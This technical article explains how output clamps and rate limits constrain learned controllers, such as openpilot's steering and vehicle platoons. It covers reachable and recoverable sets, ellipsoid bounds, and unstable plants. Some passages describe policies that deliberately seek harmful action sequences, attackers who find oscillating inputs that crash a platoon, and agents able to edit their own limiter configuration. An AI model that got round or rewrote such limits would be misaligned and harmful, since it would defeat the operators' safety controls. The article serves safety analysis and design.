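# How much safety bounded actions and rate limits buy for learned controllers

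## Learned controllers, action limits and two kinds of guarantee

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that repeatedly measures a physical system and acts on it to make it behave in a desired way. In a learned controller, the rule that links measurements to actions comes from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from an engineer's equations. Nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network what it will do in every situation, so engineers often cap the size of each action and how fast the action may change. These limits are easy to add and always hold, but how much safety they provide is harder to state, because a car can stay within both limits while steering gently off the road.

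For example, openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai, steers a car to keep it in its lane. The car is the *plant*, the system under control. Its *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next. Here these are its position in the lane, heading, speed and wheel angle. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations, here mostly camera images, into *actions*, such as a torque on the steering column. The action moves the car, the cameras record a new scene, and the policy computes the next action, forming a feedback loop.

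### The two limiters

Write v for the action that the policy requests and u for the action that the plant receives. If U is the largest permitted size, the *magnitude limit*, or clamp, is

u = max(-U, min(U, v)).

Requests between -U and U pass unchanged, and requests outside that range become the nearer bound. *Saturation* occurs when a request exceeds a limit and the plant receives the limit instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on protective components for controllers, gives the clamping formula for U = 1 and calls it a hard clamp. A smooth clamp such as tanh(v) approaches the bound gradually, but it also slightly alters requests inside the range.

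The *rate limit* compares each output with the one before it. If the controller acts every Δt seconds and R is the greatest permitted rate of change, then at every step k

|u(k) - u(k-1)| ≤ R Δt.

The limiter moves the output from its last value towards the requested value by at most R Δt. A robot with many motors needs a separate cap for each because some joints can move faster than others. The hip joints of the Unitree H1 humanoid, for example, can change position 2.2 times as fast as its ankles, according to *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026).

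Suppose U = 10, R = 20 per second and Δt = 0.1 seconds. The output starts at 0 and may move by at most 2 per step.

| Step | Requested v | After the clamp | Applied u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | -15 | -10 | 8 |
| 8 | -15 | -10 | 6 |

The policy reverses its request completely at step 7. Even if the request then stays at -15, the output stays positive until step 10 and turns negative only at step 12.

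Many learned controllers are trained with a different kind of clipping, and the shared name causes confusion. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a widely used training algorithm that improves a policy through a series of updates. For each recorded action, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. The training objective clips this ratio to the interval from 1 - ε to 1 + ε, with ε = 0.2 for instance, which removes the incentive to push the policy further in one update. This clipping does not bound motor commands, because a policy can output an extreme torque with the same probability before and after an update, and the ratio is then exactly 1, which is within the interval.

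Bounding the action takes a separate step. PPO usually samples actions from a normal distribution, which has no bounds. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents an implementation that adds a wrapper to clip each action to the valid range. The implementation stores the unclipped action as training data, which affects learning. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko–Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (Rodrigues, 2026) uses both mechanisms to damp the vibrations of a simulated beam, with ε = 0.2 for the updates and a cap of 20 on the action, and warns against confusing them. In the simplest simulation, the action peaked at about 0.25 over the measured interval, so it never reached the cap in that interval.

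### Why the limits sit outside the policy

A limiter is a few lines of code, and a person can prove what it does. Miné's *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* gives a rate limiter written as one short loop, with an input between -128 and 128 and a permitted change per pass between 0 and 16. The output stays between -128 and 128 because each new output is either the input or a point between the previous output and the input.

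Automating even that small proof takes some care. Miné shows that a standard analysis, which tracks the range of each variable separately, lets the bound grow by 16 with every pass of the loop and can end in a warning about an overflow that cannot happen. He fixed this with an analysis that also tracks relations between variables. *Succinct Representations for Abstract Interpretation* (2012) reports a similar failure on a limiter typical of automotive or avionics code, where the true bound is ±100,000 but the classical method finds none. So the description "a few lines that engineers can check" holds if they use a suitable tool or do the proof by hand.

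No comparably short argument exists for a neural network. The policy Rodrigues trained has two inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards, yet it contains about 4,400 learned numbers, none of which means anything by itself. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge some success in verifying neural controllers but argue that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. They would put the effort into a separate protective component. Verifying that component takes no more work when the policy is larger, and it doesn't have to be repeated after retraining. They add that the component should raise confidence in the whole system, but that designers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

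comma.ai builds openpilot on this principle. The code that enforces its safety limits is written in C and has its own tests, according to the *openpilot Documentation*, and the company's page *Safety* adds that strict coding rules of the kind common in the car industry apply to the safety-relevant parts. A company blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, draws the consequence that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network, so users may swap in another one. The same post lists three principles on which the safety model rests, and the first is that the driver must always be paying attention. That condition concerns a human being, and no line of limiter code can enforce it.

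### Guarantees about outputs and guarantees about states

A limit gives an *output guarantee*, meaning that each u(k) stays within its size and rate caps for every possible sequence of requests. This guarantee holds from the first step and for any plant. Liao and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for robot joints, showing that their mapping returns a command within both caps whatever number the network produces. The theorem does not model the robot's body or the floor.

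Such a guarantee has some value in itself, because commands that change too fast can trip a motor's overcurrent protection or permanently damage a joint, and the theorem rules them out. It rules out very little else, as the experiments in the same paper show. On a simulated humanoid, with one training algorithm, the new mapping had an average task score of 5,620, while an older mapping with the same hard guarantee averaged 2,742. Neither ever broke a rate limit. Task score does not measure safety, but two controllers that both stay within the limits can evidently move a body in very different ways.

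A *state guarantee* is about where the plant ends up. Let x(k) be the state and d(k) the disturbance at step k, such as wind or a slippery patch, and let the plant evolve as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)).

The guarantee is then that x(k) stays in an acceptable set S for every permitted sequence of actions, every disturbance up to a stated size and every step up to time T. Proving this requires knowing f, the disturbances and T, and the limiter provides none of these.

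The lane-keeping numbers show how much the extra facts matter. comma.ai follows international standards for its steering limits, and states that they translate to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways deviation of one metre. Assuming a constant sideways acceleration a, the deviation after t seconds is ½at², so a is about 2.5 metres per second squared. After two seconds at the same actuation, the car is about five metres off its line, which is more than the width of a lane, even though every output was within the limits. The limits therefore keep the car within a metre for 0.9 seconds, and after that it stays within a metre only if a driver has taken over.

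The safety that action limits provide depends as much on the plant, the system being controlled, as on timing. A steering angle that produces a mild drift in town produces roughly four times the sideways acceleration at twice the speed, so a fixed cap on the angle does not set a fixed cap on the motion. comma.ai's blog post also relies on the rule that doing nothing is always a safe option in a system of this class. That is a fair description of a car with an alert driver, but zero output is among the most dangerous commands for an aircraft that tips over when nobody corrects it.

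The near-crash of an F-16 in May 2016 illustrates the same point. The student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, credit the rescue to an automatic system that detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Limits on the pilot's inputs would not have helped, because a motionless stick satisfies any rate limit and, if centred, any magnitude limit as well.

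Guarantees about a system's state, like guarantees about a controller's output, can be independent of the policy. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) describes a learned controller for a small multi-rotor aircraft that picks from a finite menu of feedback laws instead of setting the motors freely. One mathematical certificate covers the whole menu, so the aircraft stays inside a prescribed set of states whatever order the policy picks the laws in. But the certificate holds for the nominal model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system departs significantly from it. A similar gap arises outside the control of physical machines. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), on proof checking for AI systems while they run, notes that checking a single step does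 not establish the assumptions about the environment on which the step relies.

### The safe, reachable and recoverable sets

Three sets of states let us compare actions and outcomes precisely. The *safe set* contains the states that people regard as acceptable. The *reachable set* contains every state that permitted actions can produce from a given starting state within a given time. The *recoverable set* contains every state from which permitted actions can keep the plant safe or return it to safety.

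The state of a car driving towards a wall can be plotted as a point, with distance to the wall on the horizontal axis and speed on the vertical axis. The wall is the left edge of the plot, and every point to its right is safe because the car has not hit anything. A curve rising to the right from the bottom left corner shows the distance the car needs to stop, s²/(2b) for speed s and braking b. Points below and to the right of the curve are recoverable. Points between the curve and the wall are still safe, but the car can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop.

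The reachable set starts at the car's current state and grows over time. If the car is 60 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, and the policy can command anything from full braking to an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the whole reachable set stays within the recoverable region for just under 1.2 seconds. A backup that brakes at full force within that time will always stop the car before the wall. After two seconds of full acceleration, the car has 14 metres of road left and needs 42 to stop. A tighter cap on acceleration would slow the growth of the reachable set, but a tighter cap on braking would leave fewer states recoverable.

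Authors use these words differently, which matters when comparing their theorems. Hobbs and colleagues call the acceptable states the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for states in which the controller can hold the plant for all time. Their largest achievable safe set, the viability kernel, is close to the recoverable set here, but it excludes states such as that of a car on the hard shoulder that can still steer back. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) uses a stricter condition, that some admissible control must keep the plant acceptable whatever the disturbance does. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) define a recoverable set for one given backup policy and one time horizon, so a state can lie outside the set because the chosen backup is poor, even though a better manoeuvre would have saved the plant. For robot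 motion, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) identifies the counterpart of the doomed strip in the drawing, which is the set of collision-free states on a path that leads to a collision.

### Where bad actions come from

A policy can request a harmful action by mistake, for example by steering towards the verge when it meets a road marking unlike any in its training data. A fault or an attack can also cause a harmful request, as when a sensor sticks, a memory cell flips or an intruder feeds in false images. Finally, a policy with accurate perception and good planning can pursue a harmful result because training instilled the wrong objective or somebody gave it one.

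Worst-case analysis covers all of these at once. A guarantee "for every permitted sequence of actions" applies regardless of motive, so it covers a sequence that a broken sensor produces by accident as well as one that a capable planner would choose. Hobbs and colleagues claim this breadth for a verified protective component, whose guarantee holds whatever the primary controller is.

Some causes are more likely than others to produce the worst sequence of actions. Random errors seldom push in the most damaging direction for long, so many hours of uneventful driving are good evidence about them, but weak evidence about a policy that deliberately selects harmful sequences or an attacker who waits. Designers who expect only random errors can reasonably accept looser limits than the worst case would require, which makes the machine more useful.

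The worst-case analysis covers any request that enters the limiter, but it assumes that the limiter keeps working. It therefore does not cover an intruder who can rewrite the value of U, or a software agent with permission to edit its own configuration. A protective component that depends on the state is also vulnerable to an attacker who falsifies its measurement of the state. Plain clamps and rate limiters do not have this weakness, because a clamp needs only the request and a constant, and a rate limiter needs only those and its last output.

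## Where limits do give a guarantee

A cap on a controller's output also bounds the plant's state if the plant settles by itself. An electric heater cannot make a room hotter indefinitely, because a warmer room loses more heat through its walls, and at some temperature the loss equals the heater's full power. An engineer can calculate that temperature without knowing anything about the policy that switches the heater on. If the plant does not settle, like a car drifting across its lane, a limit can guarantee safety only for a short time, which is still useful if somebody takes over before that time runs out.

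### One state variable, three outcomes

The simplest model that covers both kinds of plant has a single state variable:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k), with |u(k)| ≤ U.

Here x is the deviation from the desired operating point, and a is the factor by which that deviation changes in one step if the controller does nothing. If the plant starts at x = 0, then after k steps

|x(k)| ≤ U (1 + |a| + |a|² + ... + |a|^(k-1)),

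and some permitted sequence of actions reaches this bound exactly.

When |a| is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 - |a|), so the state always stays within U/(1 - |a|) of zero. With a = 0.9 and U = 1, the state stays between -10 and 10. A plant that starts anywhere in that range also stays in it, because from x = 10 the largest possible next value is 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10.

When a = 1, deviations do not decay, so each action adds to the last and the state can move by U at every step. When a is above 1, the plant amplifies its own deviation. The state can then grow exponentially, and beyond a certain size no permitted action can bring it back. With U = 1, the largest deviations are:

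| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

An engineer who wants to keep the deviation within M can also solve the formula for the limit, U = M(1 - |a|). With a = 0.9 and M = 5, the limit is 0.5. Disturbances count toward this limit, so if wind can push the state by 0.2 per step, the policy can push it by at most 0.3.

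The bound is sensitive to a. If the true value is 0.95 rather than 0.9, the bound for U = 1 doubles from 10 to 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. A guarantee for a plant that barely settles therefore needs a very accurate model of the plant.

The sign of a matters for testing. A plant with a = -0.9 swings from one side of its operating point to the other as it settles. A steady push of 1 never moves it more than 1 from that point, but a push that alternates between 1 and -1 drives it almost to 10. Tests that used only steady pushes would therefore show a tenth of the worst case.

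In this example, a rate limit of 0.1 per step doesn't lower the bound when a = 0.9, because the worst input is a constant full push. The limit only delays the approach to 10. When a = -0.9, the worst input changes by 2 at every step, which the same limit prevents. A rate limit therefore shrinks the reachable set of a settling plant only if rapid reversals drive the state further than a constant push does.

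### Enclosing the reachable set

Most plants have several actuators and several state variables that affect one another. The linear model then becomes x(k+1) = F x(k) + G u(k), where F and G are matrices, and each actuator i has its own limit U_i. The eigenvalues of F replace a as the factors by which the plant's natural motions grow or shrink at each step. The plant settles if every eigenvalue has magnitude less than 1.

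*Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) shows how to bound the state of such a plant when an attacker falsifies sensor readings or commands. The result also holds for a learned policy.

Nobody can compute the exact reachable set in general, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. They measure the distance of a state from the operating point by V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P sets how much each direction counts. Then they look for a P and a number λ between 0 and 1 such that, for every state and every input,

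V(x(k+1)) ≤ λ V(x(k)) + (1 - λ)(u₁²/U₁² + ... + u_m²/U_m²).

If all m actuators stay within their limits, the last bracket is at most m, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of V(x(k)) and a number no larger than m. If V starts at or below m, it stays there, so the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ m contains every reachable state. For the plant with one state variable, choosing λ = |a| gives exactly the bound U/(1 - |a|).

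A standard solver can find P. For a fixed λ, the requirement is a *linear matrix inequality*, which means that a certain matrix built from P must have no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest ellipsoid under such a condition is a convex problem, so the solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best solution. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues repeat the calculation for many values of λ and keep the smallest ellipsoid. They do all of this before the plant runs, so only the clamps are used during operation.

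The method does not work for an open-loop unstable plant, which moves away from its operating point when nobody controls it. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues note that the reachable set of such a plant is unbounded, so no ellipsoid can contain it.

The reverse problem is more useful to a designer. She starts from the dangerous states, such as those in which the gap between two cars is zero or less, and asks how loose the limits can be. The solver now varies the limits and P together, keeping the ellipsoid clear of every dangerous region and each limit within what the actuator can physically do. Limits of zero would satisfy both conditions but make the machine useless, so the solver also minimises the sum of 1/U_i², which favours larger limits.

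In a small example with two inputs, the original limits were about 2.8 and 3.2. Excluding one dangerous region lowered them to 2.7 and 2.3, and excluding a second on another side lowered them to 1.3 and 0.9. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, for a variant with equal limits of 2.4, the states came close to filling the ellipsoid, so the method was only slightly conservative in that case.

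Tighter limits can also keep the system from reaching states that the operators need. A follow-up paper, *Constraining Attackers and Enabling Operators via Actuation Limits* (2018), therefore also requires the reachable set to include the desired operating states. Suppose that, with a = 0.9, any x of 5 or more is dangerous but the job requires x = -7. A symmetric cap would have to be both below 0.5 for safety and above 0.7 for the job, which is impossible, but separate caps of 0.4 upwards and 0.8 downwards meet both requirements.

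### A limited input on top of a trusted controller

Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues tested the method on a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space. Three vehicles travel at 60 km/h with one metre between them. Each has an on-board controller that uses radar or lidar to measure the distance and speed of its neighbours and corrects any error. A second controller, which depends on wireless messages between the vehicles, adds its own acceleration. The attacker can replace this acceleration with any value within the set limits, but the on-board controllers keep working.

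At first the added acceleration could reach 1.1, 0.9 and 1.05 m/s² in the three vehicles, and a simulated attack that began after 25 seconds made two of them collide. The solver then set new limits of about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.17 m/s² (the paper lists their squares, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03). Under the new limits, no attack on the added input can cause a crash in the model.

However, the platoon takes longer to reach its intended speed under the new limits. In this model, the platoon's average speed error follows the equation for one state variable, with a = 0.9 and steps of half a second. The original limits let the wireless controller shift the average speed by up to 5 m/s, and the new ones by just under 1 m/s.

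The new limits keep an untrusted extra input from making the platoon unsafe, but only because the on-board controllers already stabilise the platoon. If those controllers failed while the rear vehicle accelerated at 0.17 m/s² and the one ahead of it braked at 0.22 m/s², both within the new limits, the one-metre gap would close in about 2.3 seconds, ignoring friction.

The same arrangement suits a learned policy and can work even when the plant is unstable. For example, if a = 1.1 and a trusted controller applies -0.3x, the two together behave like a plant with a = 0.8. If a learned policy may then add up to 1 in either direction, the state stays within 1/(1 - 0.8) = 5.

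The clamp has to act on the learned input before that input is added to the trusted controller's output. If it acts only on the sum, a large input from the policy can outweigh the trusted controller and hold the sum at +1, and the state then grows without bound. The trusted controller also needs an actuator strong enough to carry out its commands.

*Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (She, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the three-vehicle calculation with the same controller settings but a spacing of two metres. The resulting limits are 0.34, 0.45 and 0.34 m/s², twice the earlier values, as expected in a linear model, where doubling every input doubles every deviation. By the same proportion, a spacing of about six and a half metres would have made the original limits of around 1 m/s² safe. A designer who finds the limits too tight can therefore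 sometimes give the policy more freedom by keeping the plant further from unsafe states.

Their main proposal is to defend only some of the vehicles, on the grounds that restricting all of them wastes performance. An algorithm picks the vehicles whose inputs most influence the platoon and then sets their limits. With two of three vehicles selected, the limits rise to 0.47 and 0.68 m/s². However, the calculation sets the added input of every unselected vehicle to zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover a platoon in which those vehicles still accept wireless commands, which seems to be the case an operator would care about.

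The limits for a platoon of 20 are discouragingly tight. With 8 vehicles selected they are between 0.12 and 0.16 m/s², and with 12 they are about 0.1 m/s² or less, which changes a vehicle's speed by at most about 1 m/s in ten seconds. Some of this tightness comes from the ellipsoid method, which only requires the *sum* of the terms u_i²/U_i² to stay below the number of actuators. With 12 actuators, it allows for one of them pushing at 3.5 times its limit while the others do nothing, which the clamps make impossible. Looser limits might be just as safe, but this calculation cannot certify them.

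### Searching for the worst permitted sequence

The plant may be unable to reach a dangerous region even if the ellipsoid overlaps it. *DARIA* (Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this by searching for attacks. In a linear model, the state after T steps is a linear function of the T inputs, so a solver can look for a sequence of inputs within the limits that ends in a chosen dangerous state. The limits are too loose if it finds one. Even if it finds none, the plant may still reach another dangerous state, or reach the chosen one in more steps. Only the ellipsoid can rule out danger for all time.

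The group tried both tools on a platoon of four vehicles travelling at 30 m/s, two metres apart. The attackers control the added acceleration of the first and last vehicles and want to crash the two uncompromised vehicles in the middle. With a limit of 4 m/s², they can make the platoon collapse in two seconds by accelerating the last vehicle and braking the first.

With a limit of 2.3 m/s², the same attack fails however long it lasts, because the on-board controllers keep the vehicles apart. But the search found another sequence that causes a crash at this limit. The last vehicle accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, which sends a shock wave through the platoon, and the middle vehicles collide after eight seconds. The ellipsoid cleared the crash region, ruling out a crash under any sequence, only when the limit was lowered to 1.58 m/s².

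A test team that tried only steady full acceleration and braking would have approved the limit of 2.3. The failure resembles that of the plant with a = -0.9, in which alternating pushes do ten times the damage of steady ones. A learned policy could cause it without hostile intent, by oscillating at the wrong frequency.

Giraldo and colleagues also tested a laboratory process with four connected water tanks and two pumps. Its water levels settle because a tank drains faster as it fills. The pumps originally ran on 0 to 12 volts, and an attacker could make a tank overflow by adding a constant to the pump commands. The new limits let the first pump vary by 1.48 volts either side of its normal setting and the second by 1.65, leaving each with roughly a quarter of its original range. Under these limits, none of the study's four attacks caused an overflow, and a search over sequences of up to 5,000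 steps found no attack that would.

These calculations rest on a linear model, which Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge is accurate only near one operating point. The real outflow from the tanks rises with the square root of the water level, more slowly than in the linear model, so the water climbs higher than the model predicts. If both pumps run at their new maximum forever, the water in the fullest tank ends up about a centimetre below the rim under the linear model, but less than a millimetre below it under the square-root law with the same parameters. The limits still prevent overflow, but the model's error uses up almost all of the safety margin built into the ellipsoid.

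One advantage of this approach is that the limit can be built into hardware, which an intruder cannot rewrite. In an example from Giraldo and colleagues, an attacker can flood a tank through a valve that passes up to 470 litres per second, but not through one that passes at most 330. They also consider limits that tighten only when the system detects an attack or nears danger, which would reduce performance less, but they point out that the software adjusting these limits could itself be attacked.

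### Limits while a controller learns

Besides guarding against a policy that might do anything, limits can let a controller experiment on a working plant, as they do in data-centre cooling. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system at Google that regulates the air on a large server floor. The plant has dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. The controller must keep the air in front of the servers cool enough and maintain the pressure difference that draws that air through them, using as little power and water as possible.

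The system started with no useful model of the floor. For about three hours it changed every fan and valve at random to learn how temperatures and pressures responded. Each control followed the rule

u(t+1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)),

where v is a random number between -Δ and Δ and each step lasts 30 seconds. The range from u_min to u_max came from historical data. Where no such data exist, the group suggests starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. The cap Δ on each change was there to spare the equipment, since large changes may wear out fans and valves over time.

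After this phase, the controller used its linear model to plan ahead, and at every step it chose the plan that best met its objective. The same two limits applied, but the planner accounted for them in each plan. An external limiter instead alters a command after the policy has chosen it, and the policy may get no information about the change.

A model trained on three hours of random changes led to lower costs than one trained on a week of data from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their data showed little about how the plant behaves under other conditions. Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. The old controllers remained cheaper when the cooling water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded.

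The limits did not prove the floor safe in the way the ellipsoid method does. They kept each fan and valve within a safe range but still allowed unfamiliar combinations, such as every fan at its minimum while the servers were under heavy load. Random exploration, which varied dozens of controls independently, would almost never produce that combination, but a policy that had learned to save power might choose it. The limits were therefore good protection during random exploration, while safety in the later phase also depended on the model and on the targets for temperature and pressure. Later designs for data-centre cooling add a step that corrects an action when a thermal model predicts overheating.

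### Limits that leave time for a driver

Even the smallest constant sideways acceleration eventually carries a car out of its lane, so comma.ai designs openpilot's limits around the time a driver needs to react. According to its *Safety* page, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately, with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to respond safely.

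A separate microcontroller between the driving computer and the car enforces both. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the microcontroller keeps a variable that determines whether control messages may reach the car's network. Switching on cruise control allows the messages, and braking always blocks them. comma.ai also lets other developers modify the system, but anyone who changes the safety code must keep and pass the full set of safety tests, and can no longer use the openpilot name.

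The part of openpilot that sends commands through the limits has become almost entirely learned. The release notes for *openpilot 0.10* (2025) report that comma.ai removed the last hand-built trajectory planner from steering, and from speed control in an experimental mode. With *openpilot 0.11* (2026), it began training the driving policy entirely inside a learned simulation. These changes did not require a new argument for the limits, because the existing one does not depend on the policy.

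The standards behind comma.ai's steering limits include ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), which covers lane-keeping systems. It limits the sideways acceleration that such a system may cause to 3 m/s², and the half-second average of that acceleration's rate of change (jerk) to 5 m/s³. These magnitude and rate limits apply to the car's motion rather than to the command.

Together, the limits allow the acceleration to jump to 2.5 m/s² and reach 3 m/s² after half a second. A car accelerating this way is one metre off its line after 0.88 seconds, which agrees with the 0.9 seconds that comma.ai gives for its own limits.

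One metre is about the distance between the side of a car and the edge of its lane, so the wheels reach the line at roughly that moment. At a constant 2.5 m/s², the car has moved 3.7 metres, the width of a typical American motorway lane, after about 1.7 seconds. The driver must also cancel the sideways speed that has built up by then. If he steers back at 5 m/s², the car drifts half as far again before it stops moving sideways:

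| Driver takes over after | Deviation at that moment | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.9 s | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.7 s | 3.6 m | 5.4 m |
| 3.0 s | 11.3 m | 16.9 m |

The deviation grows with the square of the reaction time, so halving the permitted acceleration would give the driver only about 40% more time before the car reaches the line. It would also leave less steering for bends. A designer cannot make up for a slow driver with tighter limits without losing most of the system's usefulness.

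The same steering angle produces about four times the sideways acceleration at twice the speed, so a limit on motion also has to account for speed. In *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025), comma.ai redesigned the limits for cars steered by angle, starting with Teslas, so that the maximum sideways acceleration and jerk are the same at all speeds. But the limiter now depends on the measured speed. If the speed sensor reports 15 m/s when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, a limiter set to 3 m/s² will allow a turn that produces 12 m/s².

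For speed control, comma.ai caps acceleration at 2 m/s² and braking at 3.5 m/s². These limits keep the effect of a mistaken command mild. If openpilot accelerates for no reason and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car gains 3 m/s. Needless braking over the same time slows the car by about 5 m/s, which gives a driver behind a fair chance to react.

The braking limit is a drawback when the car has to stop quickly. At the limit of 3.5 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) needs about 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If an obstacle appears 56 metres ahead and only openpilot brakes, the car hits it at 22.5 m/s, three quarters of its original speed. The cap that makes false braking harmless also applies in emergencies, so the driver or a separate emergency system must supply the rest of the braking. On Teslas, openpilot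 leaves the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking switched on.

All these figures assume that the driver is watching. *Safety* calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient", and Koopman explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* why that alertness is hard to secure. Level 2 is the industry's term for systems that control speed and steering while a human supervises. Koopman writes that a driver who expects a problem may respond in a fraction of a second, but one whose attention has wandered can easily take tens of seconds to understand the situation again. A normal drive can turn into a fatal crash in less time than that.

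Better automation makes this worse. Koopman argues that if a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, no human supervisor will be ready to brake at the thousandth. His essay offers expert judgement rather than new measurements, but the steering calculation does not need a precise reaction time. The car is already several lanes away after three seconds, so it makes little practical difference whether an inattentive driver takes five seconds or thirty to react.

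Koopman's argument also supports the limits. He regards a sudden swerve that no ordinary driver could correct as a design defect, for which nobody should blame the driver. A cap on sideways acceleration and jerk prevents such swerves and leaves failures that an attentive driver can correct.

His remedy for inattention goes further than comma.ai's rule that doing nothing is always safe. He wants the car to monitor the driver, move to a safer way of driving when attention lapses, and come to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. The car needs enough steering and braking to complete that stop, so limits that are too tight, or a safety mechanism that can only switch the controller off, would prevent it.

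## Unstable systems and the loss of power to recover

A cap on braking lengthens a car's stopping distance in an emergency. For an open-loop unstable plant, the effect of a limit can be far more serious. Beyond a certain deviation, the strongest permitted correction is weaker than the plant's own tendency to run away, so the controller cannot recover. A tighter limit makes that deviation smaller.

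### The edge of the recoverable set

Take the unstable case of the model with one state variable:

x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) + u(k), with |u(k)| ≤ U.

If x is positive, the strongest possible correction is u = -U. The deviation then shrinks only if 1.1x - U is less than x, which means x < 10U. The same holds on the negative side, so the recoverable set is |x| < 10U. At exactly 10U, a full correction keeps the deviation constant, and beyond 10U the deviation grows at every step whatever the controller does.

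If a hostile or broken policy starts at x = 0 and pushes outwards at full strength, the deviation after k steps is 10U(1.1^k - 1), which is 9.5U after seven steps and 11.4U after eight. The plant is therefore beyond recovery at step 8 for any value of U. Halving the clamp halves both the deviation that the policy can cause and the largest deviation from which the plant can recover. The plant takes about seven steps longer to reach a distant fixed danger line, but a rescuer bound by the same clamp cannot use that time to save it.

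The result changes if the rescuer has a higher limit than the policy:

| Rescuer's limit | Edge of the recoverable set | Steps until the policy passes it |
|---|---|---|
| U | 10U | 8 |
| 2U | 20U | 12 |
| 4U | 40U | 17 |
| 10U | 100U | 26 |
| 100U | 1,000U | 49 |

The returns diminish quickly, because the deviation grows exponentially and each doubling of the rescuer's strength adds only about seven steps.

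Recovery from near the edge is also slow. Under full correction, the distance to the edge grows by only 10% per step. A plant at 5U needs 8 steps to return to zero, and one at 9.9U needs 49. Any further disturbance during that time can push the plant past the edge.

A steady disturbance d in the direction of the deviation uses up part of the correction, so on that side the edge moves in to 10(U - d). Here a tighter clamp does real harm. With d = 0.2, and with the disturbance helping the hostile policy, the figures are:

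| Clamp U | Edge of the recoverable set | Steps until the policy passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | none to spare |

Tightening the clamp on an unstable plant leaves less time to recover, although it protects a plant that settles by itself. At U = 0.2, even a perfect controller has no margin.

### Why the argument also covers rate limits

Gunter Stein, who worked on flight controls at Honeywell, made this problem a theme of his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. He thought his field had come to prize theorems over the physical consequences of control. In the printed version (Stein, 2003), he argues that bounded control authority can stabilise an unstable plant only *locally*, meaning from states near the operating point.

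He considers the plant's motion along one unstable direction. The plant's outward push grows in proportion to the deviation, while the controller's push in that direction has a ceiling. Once the deviation is large enough, the outward push exceeds that ceiling and the controller can't bring the plant back. This is true however the controller works, so better training can't remove the limit.

Stein adds that the argument holds for rate limits too. That is less obvious, since an actuator with unlimited strength could produce any correction if it had long enough. But the plant keeps moving while the correction builds up. In the example above, remove the clamp and let the output change by at most r per step. If u is the last output, the quantity z = x + 10u follows

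z(k+1) = 1.1 z(k) + 11 Δu(k), with |Δu(k)| ≤ r,

where Δu(k) is the change in output at step k. This has the same form as the original model, and the plant is recoverable only while |z| < 110r. With r = 0.2 the edge is at 22. If the output already stands at 2.3, then z is 23, and the plant is beyond recovery even though its deviation is still zero.

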